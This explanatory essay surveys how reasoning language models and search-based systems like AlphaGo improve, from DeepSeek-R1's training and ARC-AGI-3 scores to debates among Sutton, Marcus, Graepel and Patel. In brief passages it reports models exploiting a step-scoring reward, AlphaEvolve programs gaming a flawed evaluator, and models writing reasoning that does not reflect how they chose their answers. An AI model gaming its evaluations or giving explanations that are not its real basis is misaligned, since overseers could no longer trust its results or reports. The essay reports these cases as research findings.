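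Alpöge published the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. They confirmed that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib had already defined it, and ran several independent proof checkers. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

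Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Finding the proof had taken about six weeks.

### What is known about how Claude found the proof

HeadTopics gives the dates from Alpöge's note. The work began in earnest on 6 October, and by 20 October Alpöge was trying several approaches. A combination of existing techniques led to the breakthrough on 15 November, and the generalised proof followed a day later. The work produced more than 250,000 pages of material.

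Alpöge chose which directions to pursue, while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Claude contributed important ideas about how to combine the techniques, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also acknowledged that he did not yet fully understand some of the methods, which are outside his field.

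Mathematicians disagreed about this approach. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a different proof, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI.

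Much less is public about the search itself. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the published documents contain no procedure that others could repeat with the public version of Claude. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Published accounts identify the model only as Claude and do not report how much computation it used, how many approaches failed or whether it ran many attempts in parallel. The Lean files prove the theorem but cannot show how much of the discovery came from Claude's training, from search or from Alpöge's guidance.

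OpenAI released somewhat more information about the scale of its Navier–Stokes work. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that equals about 100 years of work by a single agent. The figure is evidence of a very large parallel search, but not of how the agents divided the problem or chose which ideas to follow.

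On 6 October OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians saw as a step towards proving it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that the proof used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. A system that can test many combinations of known techniques would have an advantage on such a problem, but so would one whose training had taught it which combinations to try first.

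## Language models that reason before answering, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first language model to reason at length in ordinary language before answering. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad with models of this kind. Like AlphaGo, these models combine a policy learned from people, reinforcement learning on clear results and extra computation for each problem, but most of them do not use an explicit search tree.

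### Learning from text and from checked answers

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it is a policy. It learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, much as AlphaGo's first policy learned to predict an expert's next move. To predict the next line of a proof or a program, it has to learn which steps people find sensible at that point. It acquires a quick, fallible sense of what to try in almost any subject people write about, whereas AlphaGo's policy covered only Go.

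Researchers call the result of this first stage a base model. A base model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of computation. If it writes out intermediate steps, each one becomes input for the next, so the text serves as working memory. By 2022 researchers had found that just asking a model to think step by step improved its answers.

Reinforcement learning then teaches the model which kinds of written reasoning lead to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental model, R1-Zero, started from a base model with 671 billion weights and repeated these steps:

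1. The model writes 16 separate answers to a question, each with its reasoning first.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Apart from a reward for the correct layout, only the final answer counts.
3. The program compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group: advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
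4. Training makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average answer less likely. It limits the size of each change, as OpenAI Five's training did.

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

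R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, slightly more than the games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of how to reason.

The base model's training data probably included many examples of people correcting themselves, and perhaps some output from earlier reasoning models. To rule out the second source, DeepSeek applied the method to a mathematics model with 7 billion weights released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce useful reasoning without training on another reasoning model's output.

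The results of reinforcement learning still depended on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early tests, base models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights did not improve meaningfully on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Smaller models also did better with distillation, which trains them on a stronger model's outputs, than with reinforcement learning alone. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after distillation from 800,000 examples produced with R1, the finished version of DeepSeek's model.

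### How this differs from AlphaZero's cycle

| Stage | AlphaZero | DeepSeek's R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random play | Prediction of mostly human text |
| Source of experience | Games against itself, with a search before each move | 16 separate attempts at each question |
| Source of the result | Rules of the game | Known answers and software tests |
| What the policy learns from | The search's preferred moves in every position | One score for each whole answer |
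| Use after training | Tree search guided by policy and value | One long written answer |

The fourth row shows the most important difference. AlphaZero's policy gets a target from the search in every position, whereas R1-Zero is trained only on whether a whole answer was right or wrong. A correct answer may contain many useless steps, and training reinforces them too.

Eric Jang illustrated this credit-assignment problem in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026). In his example, two equally strong Go policies play 100 games of 300 moves. One game may be won by a better move, while the other wins are due to chance. A program that imitates the winners has to find that move among some 30,000. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens before it receives one score.

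*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) explains that when a model's whole answer gets one score, the variance of the training signal can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the answer's length. Scoring each step separately would make training less noisy, but developers lack a reliable way to do so.

The method still works because a good base model sometimes answers correctly and a program can check millions of attempts with little computation. AlphaZero could start from random play because every game produced a result, but a language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no successes to reinforce.

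### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A trained model can use more test-time compute by reasoning for longer or by making several separate attempts. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call these sequential and parallel scaling. In a long answer, the model can detect errors and build on earlier steps. Separate attempts cannot use one another's results, but they are less likely to all begin with the same mistake.

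DeepSeek's tests show how much it matters whether a model can use long reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained to do this, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, and taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

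1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 0.02 chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.18 for ten attempts and about 0.87 for 100. But a user who needs one answer still has to identify a correct one among the attempts.

The 100 attempts will contain two correct answers on average. If the user picks one attempt at random, the chance of success is still 0.02. Taking the most common answer may do even worse. If the model gives the same wrong answer on 10% of its attempts, that answer will receive about ten votes and the correct one about two. More attempts would make the wrong answer even more likely to receive more votes than the correct one.

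A perfect verifier would find a correct answer whenever there was one, giving the full 0.87. The benefit falls quickly when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and the user picks at random from the answers it accepts:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 100% (no verifier) | 0.02 |

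Correct answers are so rare here that a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept more wrong answers than correct ones. Large-scale sampling is therefore most useful where a proof checker or thorough software tests can reject nearly every wrong answer.

The formula also assumes that every problem has the same chance of success. If the model solves half the problems with probability 0.04 and can never solve the others, its average success rate is still 0.02, but 100 attempts will solve only about 49% of the problems. R1 showed a similar pattern on AIME, where at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems, only about ten points above its accuracy with a single attempt. R1's most common answer was correct on 86.7% of the problems, so majority voting achieved most of that gain without a verifier.

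### Teams of agents with tools

Developers also use language models as agents, which act through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, then read the results. Several agents can divide a large task, test each other's work and share their findings. This combines long reasoning with parallel work, and the tools supply information that the models could not get by reasoning alone.

One of Anthropic's engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from scratch. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and windows. The project shows that a language model can organise work on this scale, but without a comparison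 with a smaller team, it does not show how much the extra agents helped. Programmers can also test software piece by piece, which makes it easier to divide than many other tasks.

### Why tree search is hard in language

DeepSeek also tried to improve its model with Monte Carlo tree search. The model divided its answers into marked steps, and a value model guided the search through them. DeepSeek trained both models on the answers the search found, then repeated the process, much as AlphaZero does.

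The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A Go player has at most 361 legal moves, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write a 20-token step in 10^100 ways. DeepSeek limited the number of branches at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre options.

The second obstacle was the value model, which had to predict from unfinished reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. Its errors affected every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one well enough for each cycle to improve on the last. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, but steps were hard to define and check, and the language model learned to exploit the scoring. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could help a trained model but that repeated self-improvement through search remained a major challenge. It added that its failures did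 not prove the approach impossible.

Jang gave another reason on the Dwarkesh Podcast. AlphaGo's selection rule relies on trying the same moves many times, but a language model will almost never write exactly the same step twice. Nearly every branch therefore has a count of zero or one, and such counts are little help in choosing where to search next. AlphaProof avoids much of this problem by merging tactics that have the same effect.

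A reasoning model may search loosely within its text by trying an approach, abandoning it and returning to an earlier point. But it keeps no separate record of the branches or their values, and it can forget or misjudge what it has already tried. Jang said that the question of tree search for language models was still unsettled, and thought that looking ahead along several paths might return in a different form.

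*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov and Kuratov, 2026) found that an AlphaZero-style search became less accurate with more computation. The tests used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Replacing the search's selection rule removed the decline, and accuracy reached 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24.

Most of the improvement came from sequential halving. With eight candidate steps and 96 simulations, the search could give each candidate four simulations, drop the worse half, then give the remaining four candidates eight simulations each and the last two 16 each. This method spreads the computation over a fixed set of candidates and does not depend on an exploration bonus. The result shows that part of the earlier failure came from the selection rule, but these problems are much easier than those that leading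 reasoning models solve.

*DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search during training to help a model find correct solutions that ordinary sampling missed. It set a record for models with 1.5 billion weights, with an average of 62.95% on mathematics tests, and used 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours. This is evidence that search can make training more efficient for small models. It is unclear whether search would help the largest models as much, because they already find more correct solutions by ordinary sampling.

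### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already produce. They compared models before and after this training on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems on one mathematics test than its trained version.

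An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A but removed its small chance of solving problem B. AlphaGo's self-play policy had a similar drawback. It played better than the human-trained policy, which was more varied, but guided the search less well.

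To check whether the base models had guessed, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model solved 25 of these problems and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them, while the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. In addition, the base models assigned relatively high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could already produce them. Distillation, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

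This is good evidence that the training methods Yue and colleagues tested narrowed the models' range. The gains still matter, since a user without a verifier cares mainly about the first answer. The study covered only models with at most 32 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

A direct reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A curriculum introduces problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. DeepSeek's advantage formula suggests why the order might matter. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 0.16% of the time, so the model almost never learns from the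 problem. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 5%, 56% of groups contain a success. DeepCubeA's training solved the same difficulty with lightly scrambled cubes, and the Generals.io training did so with early games in which the generals were close together.

AlphaProof is also evidence that the limit does not always apply, because its training brought gains that extra search with earlier versions could not match. But it learned from individual proof steps checked by Lean, so this does not show that training with one score per answer would achieve the same.

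Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a trillion to one in ten, the model has gained an ability for any practical purpose, even though the base model could in principle have produced the solution.

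### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

The tests above used problems with known answers. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People solved all 135 games. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason as long as it likes between them. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

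Later scores depended heavily on what the test setup allowed a model to remember:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

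The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. At that time, the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's own setup kept it and summarised older material. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by September the standard setup let a model carry forward notes it selected, and the adapted setup preserved the model's reasoning between actions. The November scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

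François Chollet, who devised the test, considers an adapted setup fair if every customer can use it and nobody designed it for ARC-AGI-3. Help designed for particular games can fail on others. With a handmade setup, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The adapted scores in the table are therefore meaningful, but they measure the model together with its memory system, so comparisons between companies are safest on the standard setup.

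GPT-6 Astra also benefited from longer reasoning. On the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000. Thinking more before each action led the model to take fewer actions, which saved more than the extra reasoning cost. With the adapted setup, the model scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium to maximum.

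GPT-6 Astra often wrote down a game's rules as short logical statements, then used them to track the position and plan its moves. These statements served much the same purpose as MuZero's learned model, but GPT-6 Astra wrote them during the test instead of learning them from millions of practice games. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported little evidence that language models improved when they repeatedly played the board game Earthborne Rangers. AlphaZero's weights are updated after its practice games, but a language model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so it has to rely on its notes and the text in its context.

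### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI also tested language models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues' work. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

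In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

The models also preferred their own work to better human work. This limits the value of extra attempts, because a model that cannot recognise the better result cannot reliably select it. The test has few tasks and covers one organisation, but it measures performance on work for which no automatic verifier exists.

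### Chess without a chess engine

Chess has exact rules and plentiful data, yet language models have played it poorly. In July 2026, the best model on *ChessBench*, a set of chess tests for language models, was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with a rating of 1,149, according to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a York University blog post partly written by Claude. Gemini lost up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move. When the testers gave a Claude Opus model a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out which moves the position allowed.

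A chess engine always has an exact position and a program that generates the legal moves. A language model without tools has to work out the position and the legal moves from text, and one mistake spoils any look-ahead that follows. More written reasoning does not necessarily help. An older OpenAI model that predicted the next move without reasoning had an estimated rating of about 1,700, though on a different scale.

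Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tried several ways to teach chess to a model with 7 billion weights before reinforcement learning. Training on written explanations of alpha-beta search, including branches, values and pruning, made the model worse. They suggest these texts contained too many stock phrases and too few moves and evaluations. Training it to give the best move directly, or the best sequence of four to six half-moves, worked much better. The finished model beat a general-purpose model with about 17 times as many weights on several of their tests.

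A model trained on single moves and one trained on sequences of moves reached similar strength. After reinforcement learning, the single-move model often wrote reasoning that did not match the move it chose. Its reward depended on the move, so its explanation did not have to be the real basis for the choice. The model trained on sequences wrote reasoning that agreed with its move more often. A long written analysis is therefore weak evidence that a model found its answer by looking ahead.

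Dionisopoulos and colleagues knew of no language model that had reached competition level in chess through verbal reasoning. The *ChessBench* results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best model in those results scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and Fable 5.2 scored 79% in November. The newest models may therefore also play chess much better.

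## The dispute over where further gains will come from, 2018 to 2026

Some researchers have cited AlphaZero as evidence that a program can learn almost everything from experience, while others have cited it to show how much a program gains from structure that people design. The argument has since spread to language models, and the mathematical results of 2026 have changed some forecasts of how soon AI will match human experts.

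### Marcus on what AlphaZero had built in

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from a blank slate ("tabula rasa"), without human knowledge. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. He treated an agent's abilities as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and very little a. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules, the layout of the board, Monte Carlo tree search, a convolutional network and a procedure that exploited the symmetries of the Go board. Marcus pointed out that even DeepMind's decision to drop the symmetry procedure for chess probably drew on human knowledge.

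Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which learned from the screen and the score without being given the rules or using tree search. He assumed that the Atari program could not have mastered Go unchanged, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure, but he had no test of this. He expected AlphaZero's design to work for two-player games without chance or hidden information, and to become less effective on problems less like these.

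Later results support some of this. Poker programs needed a different kind of search, and Diplomacy programs needed human games. Outside games, Dean puts the gain from MuZero's method at about 4% in both video compression and memory allocation on chips. He puts the gains from more specialised successors at 5% to 30%. But Marcus had also expected that a system that played both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either program had. MuZero played both with one method and learned its own substitute for the rules, although its developers still supplied the tree search.

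### Sutton's "bitter lesson" and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He based this on the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they build in human knowledge, which helps immediately. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it, above all search and learning, overtake the handcrafted ones.

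Chess is one of Sutton's examples. As Econlib (2026) retells it, brute-force search on special hardware beat approaches that relied on chess knowledge. Deep Blue is an imperfect example, because its designers also built into its chips every evaluation term they could find in chess books.

Sutton and Marcus can both cite AlphaZero as support for their views because they classify tree search differently. Marcus counts it as built-in structure, while Sutton counts it as a general method that uses computation to improve play. They agree about what the program contained but disagree about whether the next step is to add more structure, as Marcus recommends, or to remove it and use more computation.

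Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that it left out human ingenuity and cost. Convolutional networks, for example, work well on images because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears. A network could perhaps learn this from data, but only with far more computation. Brooks thought researchers should compare the total cost of each solution, including the human work that went into it.

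### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, went further than Sutton's 2019 essay. He thinks human examples become unnecessary and also hold a system back. Fortune (2026) reports that he called language models powerful but limited by human knowledge, and said that going beyond that knowledge would require systems that "actually figure things out for themselves". In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data.

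Both have since founded companies to pursue this. According to The Decoder, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Sutton started Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning while people use them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, which programs generate for training, "a big mistake".

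Google DeepMind (2026), Silver's former employer, wrote that general AI will need to combine the world knowledge in the company's Gemini models, the search and planning techniques of AlphaGo, and specialised tools such as its protein-structure program AlphaFold.

### Graepel's case against language models

In autumn 2026 Thore Graepel argued in MIT Technology Review that language models do not reason. He began with move 37, which he attributes to search, according to the summary in ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*. Others often describe the move as a flash of machine intuition.

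The fullest account of the argument is 新浪科技's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026). Graepel borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). AlphaGo's networks supplied the first and its search the second. A language model, he argues, has only the first. When it writes out its reasoning, it is still predicting one token after another, and no separate mechanism tests the result. He makes three charges:

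1. A language model keeps no explicit record of which hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each and which questions remain open.
2. It does not separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge, because its weights contain both.
3. It often reaches an answer in one way and then describes another.

Graepel thinks these faults matter most in fields such as medicine, where people need to find out whether a mistaken diagnosis came from bad evidence, a false assumption or a faulty inference.

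Graepel's proposed system would keep a record like AlphaGo's game tree, but of claims instead of moves. It would list what the evidence has established, ruled out and left in doubt. Each step of reasoning would change this record, for example by drawing a conclusion or choosing the next experiment. Language models could suggest the steps, and an independent judge would score each one by how much uncertainty it removed. Graepel left Google DeepMind to found a company that will work on this, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, welcomed the article and said real reasoning must involve search.

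Some experimental evidence supports the third charge. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the written steps of leading open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered the models' scores. But by the same figures, 40% to 70% of the steps had a larger effect, so the answers did depend partly on the written reasoning.

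### Duvenaud's reply

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, answered on X that all three charges also apply to people. Nobody can inspect a person's brain and read off a list of hypotheses, and people also invent reasons after the fact. He asked whether he himself would count as able to reason by this standard.

Graepel replied that people do not reason well unaided either. He said they do much better with pencil and paper, and become excellent reasoners only when they follow the scientific method strictly. Duvenaud then suggested that language models with similar tools would count as reasoning by Graepel's definition, and asked whether Graepel planned to build such tools.

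This exchange narrows the disagreement considerably. If reasoning depends on notes and procedures as well as on the mind that uses them, a language model with no internal search tree may still be able to reason with the right tools. The remaining question is whether adding tools to an ordinary model is enough or the system needs a different design. Graepel believes it needs a different design. He told another questioner that frontier laboratories are betting on scale, and that scale will not produce reasoning that people can audit.

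Another critic called the article pointless because language models already do many things well. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let a language model choose a medical treatment. The critic conceded that language models did not yet meet these standards, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the models' design.

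### Patel's new forecast and Erdil's slower one

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) changed his forecast because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade or more away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

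Patel's argument depends on a similarity between mathematics and AI research. Current models solve well-defined problems by trying for a very long time and connecting ideas from many fields. Mathematicians also want new concepts, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. AI companies, however, mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, whether or not anyone understands why the methods work. Patel therefore expects the same abilities to be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

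He also cites signs that AI already speeds up AI development. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's rate of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

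Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks rapid acceleration is possible but unlikely in the near future. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he describes the crux as the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems find ways to use a fixed supply of computation and data more efficiently, the better systems find further improvements, and the cycle continues through many tenfold gains. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

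These writers disagree about whether search has to be a separate component, what human examples contribute, how far progress depends on exact verifiers, and how long more computation will be worth paying for.

### Search as a separate component

Graepel claims that explicit search makes a system more capable and makes its reasoning easier to audit.

The evidence from Go strongly supports his view on capability, since search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network. But expert performance does not always require a separate search. DeepNash in Stratego and the Generals.io agent reached the top level without search, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind won olympiad gold with models that reason in ordinary language. DeepSeek's failure to make tree search work in language is weaker evidence, because it may be due to the methods it tried.

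Nicky Case and Nora Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It uses handwritten pattern detectors to guide a search for short programs that explain the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger describe as better than either alone. The result shows that explicit search can be very cheap and can add something to a neural network, but it doesn't show that a strong system needs explicit search, since leading language models now score far higher.

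A decisive experiment would develop one trained model into two versions, giving each the same total computation for training and use. One would reason in ordinary text, and the other would keep an explicit search tree and use a separate evaluator. Both would be tested on new problems with increasing amounts of computation. If the tree version's lead grew, Graepel would be right about capability. If the two performed equally well, the search could just as well take place within the text.

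Auditing needs a different test. Anyone can check a Lean proof without knowing how the model found it, but a diagnosis can't be checked this way. Researchers could plant a false piece of evidence in a medical case and see whether people can trace the resulting error using only the system's record. They could then remove the evidence and check whether the conclusion changes as the record implies. An ordinary language model that kept good notes might pass. When given an unfamiliar game, GPT-6 Astra tends to write down the rules as logical statements. This suggests that a model can keep a useful record without a new design, which favours Duvenaud's view.

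### Human examples as a limit or a starting point

The best evidence for Silver's view is AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games, though the two programs also differed in other ways. The evidence against it is at least as strong. AlphaStar could barely play without human games, self-play alone produced Diplomacy programs that could not cooperate with people, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to start from a model already trained on human writing about mathematics.

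A system that needs human examples at the start can later go beyond them. Claude learned from human text and then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no person had managed, so human training data does not confine a model to known results. A model may still favour known kinds of idea. Patel says the recent mathematical discoveries came largely from searching for and matching existing ideas, and Ord sees little evidence that models can move from new results to new concepts.

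Researchers could settle part of this dispute in a game by training two copies of the same network until neither improved, one starting from human play and the other from random play. If the copy that started from random play ended up stronger, that would mean human examples limit how strong the network can become. If the two ended up equally strong, human examples would only have saved training time.

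Language has no equivalent of random play, but researchers could train a model only on text written before a known discovery. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests a demanding version of this test, in which a model that has read nothing later than 1700 tries to work out general relativity. Success from reading alone would count against Silver, while success only after running experiments and learning from the results would support him.

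Patel also reports a finding that is in tension with Sutton's dismissal of synthetic data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which models learn to predict text) than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. However, the study concerns how well models learn from text, while Sutton wants agents to learn from the results of their actions, so it cannot show which approach would lead to more progress.

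### Progress without an exact verifier

Nearly all the clearest successes had an exact way to check results, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker. Patel argues that AI research has good checks too. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements also tend to carry over from one task to another. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation and later worked for images.

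Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, replied that most of the difficulty lies in defining measures that a system cannot exploit. Some of AlphaEvolve's programs raised their scores through a flaw in the evaluator, which supports her point. Patel also acknowledges that success with exact checks has not made models good at everything. He told his general manager, Max Farrens, that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit Patel's videos. He had once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether olympiad gold would mean general intelligence, and Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. In *AI and the future of math*, Patel says Sanderson was right.

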